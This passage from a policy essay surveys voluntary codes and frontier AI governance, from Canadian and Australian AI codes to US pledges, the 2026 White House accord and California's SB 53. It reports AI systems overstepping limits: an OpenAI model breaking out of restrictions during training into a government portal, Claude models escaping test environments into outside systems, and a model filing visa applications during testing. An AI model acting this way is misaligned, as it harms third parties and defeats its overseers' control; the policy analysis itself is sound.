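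This reply is strongest for Ofcom's codes, because Parliament wrote the duties and could reject the codes. A minister can direct Ofcom to change a draft but cannot require a particular measure, and normally has to publish the reasons for the direction. Platforms are free to use measures other than those in the codes.

The reply is less convincing for the EU code. "Systemic risk" is so broad that a platform can hardly know in advance what will satisfy the Commission, which also chairs the code's task force and decides on fines. Griffin notes that the Commission's first major publication on how platforms should reduce these risks concerned Russian disinformation and clearly indicated that platforms should remove more of it. Critics objected that some of this material was legal.

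Officials can probably apply this kind of pressure most easily before a statute takes effect, because they can already threaten a company but have not yet made a decision it could challenge in court. Twitter was in that position when Breton and Jourová criticised it in 2023. When the Commission fined X two and a half years later, it had to name the articles X had broken, and X could appeal to the EU courts.

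## Privacy and AI codes whose statutes never arrived

The British and EU codes on online content each led to binding duties under a statute. The United States published a voluntary code on consumer privacy while it planned legislation, and Canada and Australia did the same for AI, but none of the planned statutes passed. Canada's code is still in place, although the bill it was supposed to lead to failed. Australia dropped its plan for binding rules in December 2025 and announced a different one less than eight months later.

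### The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights

The Obama administration published its Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in February 2012. The United States had privacy statutes for particular subjects, such as medical records and credit reports, but no general one for the data that websites and apps collect. The blueprint's seven rights would, for example, let consumers see and correct their data and require companies to use it in ways that fit the context in which people had provided it.

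The administration planned to give the rights some force through voluntary codes of conduct. The Commerce Department would bring companies and privacy groups together to write a code for each subject. A company that publicly adopted a code and then broke it would risk a deception case from the FTC. Liu recalls that Obama also promised to "work with Congress to put [the rights] into law".

The participants in the talks took a year to draft a code on short privacy notices in mobile apps, finishing in July 2013. The code covered how an app tells users what data it collects but did not limit the collection. Talks on facial recognition began in 2014, but the privacy groups walked out in June 2015 because industry representatives would not agree that a company should need permission to identify a stranger on the street. The remaining participants published best practices in 2016.

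The administration released a draft privacy bill in February 2015. Under it, the FTC would have enforced consumers' privacy rights, and companies that followed an FTC-approved code would have had a safe harbour. Industry called the bill a barrier to innovation. According to Liu, advocacy groups including the Center for Democracy & Technology and Consumer Watchdog complained that it was full of loopholes and would pre-empt stronger state laws. Changes that satisfied one side would have annoyed the other. Republicans now controlled both houses of Congress, and no member sponsored the draft.

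The administration also could not use its own purchasing to spread the codes, as it had with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. A company faced no consequences under a code it never adopted.

Congress passed no general privacy statute in the following decade, and states wrote their own, starting with California in 2018. The advocacy groups' objection to pre-emption looks better in hindsight. If the draft had passed as written, it might have blocked California's law, and a weak federal standard could have lasted for years, so the groups were arguably better off with the bill lapsing.

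### Canada's bridge to a bill that died

Canada's government already had a bill in Parliament when it wrote its AI code. It had introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. The Act would have regulated private companies' AI systems, focusing on "high-impact" ones that could affect health, safety or human rights. The House of Commons approved the bill at second reading in April 2023 and sent it to a committee. But ChatGPT had appeared since the government drafted the bill, and ministers wanted something in place for generative AI before the Act took effect.

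The Canadian government opened a consultation in early August 2023 and launched the code on 27 September. Its announcement, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023), described the code as a "critical bridge" to the Act. Wang and colleagues note that companies that signed the White House pledges that year similarly promised to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

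The full terms are on the website of Canada's industry department (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). Signatories "commit to working to achieve" six outcomes: accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight, and validity and robustness. The code lists 18 measures under these headings. Developers of widely available systems take on 16 of them, and organizations that only manage the operation of such systems take on six. The developers' measures include outside audits before release, adversarial testing, a description of the training data, and a free method for detecting content the system generated. None of the 18 measures requires signatories to report their compliance to the government.

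The department lists 46 signatories. They include IBM, Salesforce, BlackBerry, the telecoms company TELUS and Cohere, Canada's best-known developer of language models. Some others are unlikely to develop general-purpose models, such as Quebec's regulator of real estate brokers and CNIB, a charity for blind people. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list, though this does not show that they refused to sign. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, did refuse publicly, saying that Canada needed more builders and fewer referees.

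The bill never left the committee. Critics complained that the government had not consulted the public before introducing the Act and had left its most important terms to later regulations. The minister responded with long amendments, which the committee then had to study. In January 2025, when the committee had held the bill for 20 months, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and prorogued Parliament for political reasons unrelated to the bill. This ended the session and every unfinished bill with it. MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* explains that a new Parliament would have to introduce a new bill.

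The code stayed in place after the Act died. In March 2025, the government published a guide for organizations that manage AI systems and announced six new signatories, including the bank CIBC and Intel, bringing the total to 46, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025). The list still had 46 signatories in June 2026, so the code had apparently made no net gain in 15 months. In July, the OECD (2026) still described it as a current voluntary commitment.

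Outsiders can check some of the promises, for example by looking for a published description of a model's training data, but they cannot easily tell whether a signatory tests for bias or assesses risks before release. A company that has stopped doing these things can stay on the list, because the code sets no date for renewing the pledge.

Ministers in the government elected in 2025 were less interested in a general AI law. Evan Solomon, the first minister for AI, said soon after taking office that he would put more emphasis on the technology's economic benefits and less on regulation. In June 2026 the government released a new AI strategy and a separate privacy bill (Karadeglija's *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies* (2026)). It also introduced Bill C-34, which would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots, a much narrower measure than the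 lost Act. Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*, quotes Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada, who thinks the bill's effect will depend heavily on the details.

Some of the topics the code covers may still be addressed separately in binding law. In July 2026 Solomon asked Canadians for their views on AI transparency (BNN Bloomberg, *Human or AI bot?*, 2026), and the code has asked organizations since 2023 to identify systems that people could mistake for humans. The government has also kept using voluntary instruments. In November it signed an international declaration on AI safety and security with other governments and developers including Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

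### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia published its voluntary standard and its proposal for binding rules together. In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, launched the Voluntary AI Safety Standard and opened a consultation on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. It ran for four weeks, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024). The standard asked organizations that develop or use AI to:

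1. set up and publish a process for accountability
2. manage risks
3. protect their systems and govern the data they use
4. test systems and monitor them after deployment
5. keep humans able to intervene
6. tell people when they are dealing with AI or its output
7. let people challenge decisions that affect them
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
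10. consult the people their systems affect.

The proposed mandatory version kept the first nine guardrails almost unchanged. It replaced consultation with a conformity assessment, which means demonstrating and certifying that a system complies. The rules would have covered high-risk uses and the most capable general-purpose models. The government asked whether to put the rules into existing laws, a new framework statute or an AI Act for the whole economy. A company that followed the standard could therefore have prepared for most of the expected law, much as British platforms could with the interim codes.

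The standard had no signatories, so there is no list of companies to check. Survey results that Husic released at the launch suggest that asking companies would not have been reliable. Of the Australian businesses surveyed, 78 percent believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but only 29 percent were right.

The consultation drew more than 300 responses, and industry argued that the guardrails could hinder productivity and innovation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended against them in an interim report. It preferred existing laws that apply whatever technology a company uses, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026). In October the government replaced the standard with its Guidance for AI Adoption, which condensed the ten guardrails into six practices.

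The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 then set the mandatory version aside "at this time". The plan also ruled out a standalone AI Act, according to *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, a summary by the law firm MinterEllison. The government would instead "continue to build on Australia's robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks" (quoted in IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*). A new AI Safety Institute would test models and share information about their risks. In the plan's chapter on safety, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), the government promised to add "targeted laws where needed".

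The legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the decision a "major reversal". MinterEllison thought the light-touch approach seemed designed to speed up investment. The government's reasoning was reasonable enough for many ordinary uses of AI. For instance, a company that misleads its customers through a chatbot already breaks consumer law. But existing law mostly lets people complain after something has gone wrong, while several of the guardrails, such as testing and record-keeping, would have applied before any harm occurred.

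### Australia's return to binding rules

The plan lasted about seven months, until Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory national standards for AI and a new Office of AI in his own department on 15 July 2026. Most of the detail was about data centres, whose operators would have to underwrite new power supplies and pay the full cost of connecting to the grid. Albanese also promised to stop companies training AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control. The government expected to legislate early in 2027 (Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*).

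Even then Albanese did not return to the 2024 proposal. He said the government did not aim to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might then miss out on investment altogether (Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*).

An incident on 18 June later pushed the government further. An OpenAI model bypassed its restrictions during training and broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, and then only in a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The company apologized for the breach and its slow response.

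Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One was to consider making companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. On 10 November Albanese announced a safety regulator to oversee every frontier AI company operating in Australia. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and notify the government quickly of incidents. Albanese called Australia a "first mover", though California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report serious incidents.

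The breach casts doubt on the claim that existing law was enough. Months later it was still unclear whether it had broken any Australian law, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). But the breach also gives little support to the abandoned guardrails. None of the ten required notifying the government of an incident, and the proposal was aimed mainly at AI that companies sell or use in Australia, whereas this model was still in training.

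The new rules would also leave out much of what the guardrails covered. The November measures would apply only to frontier AI companies, so they would not give people a right to challenge decisions that a bank or employer makes about them using AI. Such organizations still have only the 2025 guidance and existing law to follow.

Parliament has not yet passed any of this. In late November a joint committee published more than 40 recommendations, including a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI and a mechanism for paying creators whose work trains models. The government still has to consider them, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The government has not said how large the regulator's fines would be.

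## Federal frontier AI pledges in the United States, 2023 to 2026

Canada and Australia published voluntary texts on AI while they were preparing legislation. The US government has collected two sets of pledges from frontier AI developers, in 2023 and 2026, and no federal statute has followed either. It has also used one older statute to make the same companies report on their models and another to take two models off the market, but neither measure lasted.

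### The commitments of 2023

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having staff and outsiders attack them to find dangerous behaviour. They also agreed to share information about risks with governments and one another, to reward outsiders who reported flaws, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The remaining commitments covered labels for AI-generated sound and images, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on social risks, and work on problems such as climate change.

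The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Canada's "bridge" was similar, except that Canada's ministers had a bill in Parliament and the White House did not. No federal regulation covering those issues has arrived, so the commitments still apply on their own terms and have no end date. The clause does not specify who decides when a regulation covers the same issues, or whether a state law would count.

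The July commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. A company could therefore keep selling its existing models without doing anything new.

Wang and colleagues took 30 yes-or-no questions word for word from the commitments and used them to score what all 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every question and had to justify each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team ignored leaks and press reports, so a company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

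The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. (The paper later gives this average as 22.9 percent, but its individual scores fit 17 percent.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

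These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company that guards its weights well has some reason not to explain how it does so. Other scores were generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting abuse there.

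It is also hard to tell whether the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The researchers suspect that the business practices of the companies that signed first already fitted the commitments better than those of later signers. If so, the first signers mostly promised to do what they were already doing. To make future pledges easier to judge, the researchers recommend that governments have companies publish what they did about each commitment, for example six months after signing.

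### The 2023 order and its unfinished rule

President Biden made part of the July package compulsory three months later. Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That was more computation than anyone was then known to have used on a single model. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23.

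Companies above the threshold had to report to the government on their training plans, their protection of model weights, and their red-teaming results. They had already promised in July to do the testing and protect the weights. The order gave the government no power to stop a model, but critics still argued that Congress had written the statute to secure military supplies, not to monitor software.

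The Commerce Department first surveyed developers under the order. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to report every quarter on the large models and computing clusters they planned for the next six months. Public comment closed that October, but the department had not issued a final rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order. Linklaters, a law firm, reads the revocation as a sign that the new administration wanted lighter regulation of AI.

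If the department had finished the rule, Trump's officials would probably have needed months to repeal it. Because it had not, a signature was enough. The July commitments survived because they were the companies' own promises, which no president could revoke. By the spring of 2025, companies were still publicly committed to testing their models for dangerous capabilities, but the federal government had given up its right to see the results.

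### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration returned to the subject through cybersecurity. A draft order in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to conduct a mandatory review of frontier models before release. Trump scrapped a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he feared the order "could dull America's edge", according to The Next Web. He signed a much narrower version on 2 June.

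Under section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) runs a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and its director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Other agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that joins can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

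News reports usually describe the government's access as starting 30 days before release. The order allows "up to 30 days", so a developer could offer less. It also counts those days back from the model's release to "other trusted partners", not to the public. If partners then need time to fix the weaknesses the model helps them find, the public will get the model later still.

Under section 3(c), section 3 may not be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only section 3, though many readers took it as a promise that companies would not need permission to release a model. Section 5 preserves federal agencies' powers under other laws, so an agency that could already hold up a model kept that power. Section 5 also makes the order unenforceable against the government in court, so a developer that felt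 misled could not sue over the order.

The order is much narrower than the 2023 commitments. The classified test concerns only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

### Two Anthropic models and an unpublished framework

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October analysis in *Lawfare*, a publication on national security law, concludes from these events that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

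Export controls are an unusual tool for this. A company may need a licence from the Commerce Department to send certain technology abroad or share it with foreign nationals inside the United States. A developer that sells access over the internet has customers in many countries and cannot easily tell who is using its product. That may be why an export restriction could also cut off American customers.

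They are also hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including public comment and the usual form of court review. A developer facing export controls therefore mostly cannot argue that the agency skipped a required procedure, as the companies that sued the EPA over its permit guidance could.

On 4 August, officials met the leading developers at the White House to go over the framework that the June order had called for. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, describes the framework as finished, but Forlini (2026) reported the same day that the companies were reviewing a draft. Later that week, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the meeting had produced a new voluntary framework allowing the government to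 review frontier models.

Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would share the details only with selected companies that might choose to take part. *The Information* found in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. According to Nolan's headline, smaller AI labs weren't happy with the secrecy, which is understandable because a small developer cannot prepare for a test without knowing what it measures or which models it covers.

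Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of hacking tests would show attackers what the NSA looks for. But the administration could publish most of the framework, including how long a review takes, who decides, and what happens if the government finds something worrying, without revealing the tests. Because the FAA published its 2007 drone notice, Raphael Pirker's lawyers could challenge it and a judge could examine it. Nobody outside a few companies and agencies can challenge or examine this framework.

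### Is this licensing?

The administration says that participation is voluntary and that nobody needs permission to release a model. This is largely right as a description of the law. No federal statute or regulation requires a developer to submit a model for review, and a company that ignores the framework breaks no rule. The president also rejected a draft that would have made review mandatory, which suggests that the word "voluntary" was a deliberate choice.

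The *Lawfare* view rests on what happened to the companies. Within weeks of an order that disclaimed licensing, the government had kept Anthropic's best models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to limit a release. Export control is a licensing system that Congress authorized, so in Anthropic's case the department was using a real power to license, not only applying pressure. OpenAI's case looks formally voluntary, but a request to limit a release carries more weight from a government that has shown it can impose such a limit.

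Parrillo's research on guidance supports the same conclusion. He found that firms comply with non-binding advice when they need something from the agency, and frontier developers need a great deal from the federal government, including contracts and export permission. Developers whose models are capable enough to be covered have the most to lose, so they may have little real choice about joining the framework.

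Still, two cases in one summer hardly make a licensing system. A licensing agency normally reviews every application under published criteria and within a time limit, gives reasons when it refuses, and allows appeals. No public evidence shows that the government reviews every frontier release or that it has punished a developer for declining to take part. It would be more accurate to say that the government can block a model when it is alarmed enough, and that developers have good reason to consult it beforehand.

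This arrangement may be worse for companies than a licence in some respects. A licensed drug maker knows what evidence the FDA wants and can point to its approval afterwards, but a developer that cooperates with the framework gets no guarantee that the Commerce Department will not intervene later. The public loses too, because a licensing decision would leave a record that journalists and courts could examine. NRA v. Vullo would help a developer only if officials were punishing it for its speech.

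The question would be easier to settle if a developer with a covered model declined to take part and released the model anyway. If the developer faced no consequences, the administration's account would look much stronger. But outsiders might not notice such a case as long as the framework and the list of participants stay secret.

### The accord of 29 September

In the summer of 2026, several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into outside systems without permission (Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026)). That September, 73 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and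 55 percent thought slowing AI down would be good (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)).

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly pitched the idea of an accord at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping and then drafted it (Stan, *'This is a start'*, 2026). He signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump signed as president and posted the text on his social media site. The accord has fewer than 400 words, and reports differ on its title. Mascellino calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred term for AI, while webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

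Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and includes making sure that models do not break into other systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
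3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models become more capable. This design is more orderly but narrower than the 2023 commitments, and it resembles the way companies already handle financial reporting.

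| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | 6 |
| Main subjects | Testing, sharing information, security of model weights, labels on AI content, public reports, research | Monitoring of models, an internal checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee |
| Who learns the results | The public, for some of the commitments | The board committee |
| Dates for action | None | None in the text; the companies set dates in December |
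| Relation to future law | Stay in effect until regulations cover the same issues | Companies will comply whether or not a law requires it |

None of the accord's four layers deals with theft of model weights, the weakest area in the scores by Wang and colleagues, or requires a company to publish the auditor's findings. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments and scored well on them, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. xAI signed the accord but not the 2023 commitments.

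The accord says of future law, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and the companies add that they are committed to the steps regardless. The 2023 clause had treated regulation as the eventual replacement for the promises. The 2026 accord treats it as one possibility among others and names no bill, agency or date. Legislators could still quote the accord to show that six of the most powerful companies in the field have said these steps could become law. Opponents of legislation could also quote it, arguing that companies already committed to the steps hardly need a statute.

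In AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the French lawyer Eric Barbry said that an audit, the strongest measure in the document, would not stop incidents. He also thought that companies could not ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing. The signatories were not very enthusiastic. Amodei called the accord "a start", and Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". The accord has some of the same weakness as the 2023 commitments because, as Rugaber and colleagues point out, the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them.

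Other governments wanted more than the accord provided. Eight days before it, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not sign their declaration.

### Deadlines and a demand for reports

In October the White House set up an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first action concerned an Anthropic model that, according to the State Department, had submitted visa applications during testing. The task force told AI companies to report such behaviour and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described this as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over these firms.

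The task force's leaders warned that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated", but they had no new rule to back this up. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the first official meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss any new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems.

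NHTSA's 2021 order on crash reports and the Biden order were both based on statutes. The task force has no statute to rely on, so it depends on the companies' fear of what the government might do in some other field. The June export controls have made that fear more realistic.

The charter gives the task force 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The White House also published deadlines for the accord after a meeting with the six companies on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of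 the independent board committee.

The dates make the accord much easier to check. On 1 January, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one will have broken a specific promise. That would also make a deception case against it easier.

The most important date is missing, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and receive the first report a year later. The order of the steps is also odd. The auditors will arrive a month before the companies need to have minimum standards, and each company will write its own, so an auditor may start without knowing exactly what to audit. Financial auditors can compare companies because all of them report under shared accounting rules. The six companies have agreed to meet about common standards, but the December deadlines do not cover that work.

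The roadmap is the only item a company has to announce. To learn by February whether the accord is working, the task force will probably have to ask the companies privately for the rest.

### What Congress has in front of it

Senate Democrats complained in August that the administration had been unclear about how it would govern AI, Gioino reports. A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, stalled on 29 September, the day the companies signed the accord. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act revised that bill in November, and a proposed SAFE AI Act is still only an outline. None of the three had become law by early December. One obstacle is the president, who promised on the day of the accord not to support calls for "guardrails".

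Amodei made the most detailed proposal of any signatory. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block training it considered too risky. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

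Amodei's plan, like the accord, provides for outside scrutiny, but it would give the government far more power. If an auditor finds a serious problem, the accord lets the company's own directors decide what to do, while Amodei's plan would let the government stop the work. The government would also have a clear legal basis for doing so, which would be better for developers than what happened in June, when Anthropic lost two products under a statute that Congress wrote for exports. Amodei runs Anthropic and has an evident interest in replacing improvised powers with defined ones.

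David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were seeking rules to shield them from competitors. He had praised the accord as "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence", after the 1944 conference that set up the postwar monetary system. It is fair to suspect any company that asks for regulation of seeking such protection. Small developers may struggle to pay for evaluators and risk assessments that Anthropic can easily afford, so a statute would need thresholds high enough to exempt them.

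The same charge applies at least as well to the voluntary arrangements Sacks prefers. Six large companies wrote the accord and will meet to set its standards, and the biggest developers helped review a testing framework that smaller ones may not see. A small company can at least read a bill and lobby or testify against it before it becomes law.

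## Frontier AI safety frameworks written into state and EU law

Under the White House accord, each developer writes its own minimum standards and reports on them to its own board. California, New York, Illinois and the EU also let developers write many of their own rules, but have attached legal duties to them. All four built on the developers' frontier safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes published frameworks as the centre of an emerging consensus on how to regulate frontier models.

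### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

A framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. One common threshold is giving a person with basic scientific training serious help in making a biological weapon. The developer tests each new model to see whether it has crossed the threshold. If it has, the developer needs the safeguards listed in the framework before releasing the model or, at the highest thresholds, before continuing to develop it. These might include filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the model weights.

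The testing is difficult. A developer can ask novices to plan a dangerous task with and without the model and have experts compare the results, but a poor result with the model may only mean that the novices prompted it badly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's biological threshold.

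A safety framework can make a company slow down. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and paused some internal work on it until it had stronger security. OpenAI complained of the cost and the delay to its research, which suggests the pause was more than a formality.

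### What 16 companies promised in Seoul

Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included most of the leading American developers, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu AI of China. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define the level at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. The commitments did not create a body to check on the companies or set any consequence for missing the deadline.

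Several companies published their frameworks in the last days before the Paris summit. By the end of 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, signed later.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They did poorly, with scores from 8 to 35 percent. SaferAI calculated that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would still score only 52 percent. Almost none of the frameworks put a number on the risk the company would accept, and few specified a capability at which it would stop development. The low scores on quantified risk may partly reflect how young the field is, since AI developers have far less accident data than nuclear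 engineers, who have decades of it. The missing stopping points are harder to excuse because the companies had promised them in Seoul.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its original framework, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3, published in February 2026, removed that promise. The company now commits to publishing safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It says it will delay development if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It separates the steps it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

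Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be no safer. It had also found that tests rarely show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the thresholds that were meant to be clear in 2023 had proved ambiguous. It thought that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments, which had acted more slowly than it had hoped.

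Critics replied that a promise to pause matters only when it is hard to keep, and that Anthropic had removed its promise as that time approached. Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, found the change understandable but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raises alarm.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company made the promise anyway. The new version is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for what rivals do. OpenAI had already added such an exception in April 2025, when it revised its framework to allow itself to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

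California's law on frameworks had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic made its revision, but it did little to prevent the change. Anthropic had published a separate document to comply with the law and had described its older policy as voluntary. A developer can therefore keep its most ambitious promises in a separate document from its legally binding ones.

### California makes frameworks binding

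In *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature gave a typical reason for hardening voluntary practice into law. It found that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model evading human control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful supervision.

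The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights and the risks of models it uses only internally. The law doesn't require any particular threshold or safeguard. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that developers only have to describe whether and how they assess and manage the risks. A company could comply by publishing a statement that it does very little.

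With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of internal models, normally every three months. It must not make a materially false statement anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

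The legislature weakened the bill considerably before passing it. An earlier version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept assessments of internal models from public view. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, a change that became important within a year.

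The limit of 10^26 operations lets a company know before training whether the law will apply. But as developers learn to train capable models with less computation, some of the strongest models could fall below it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that a broad definition of frontier AI burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses dangerous ones.

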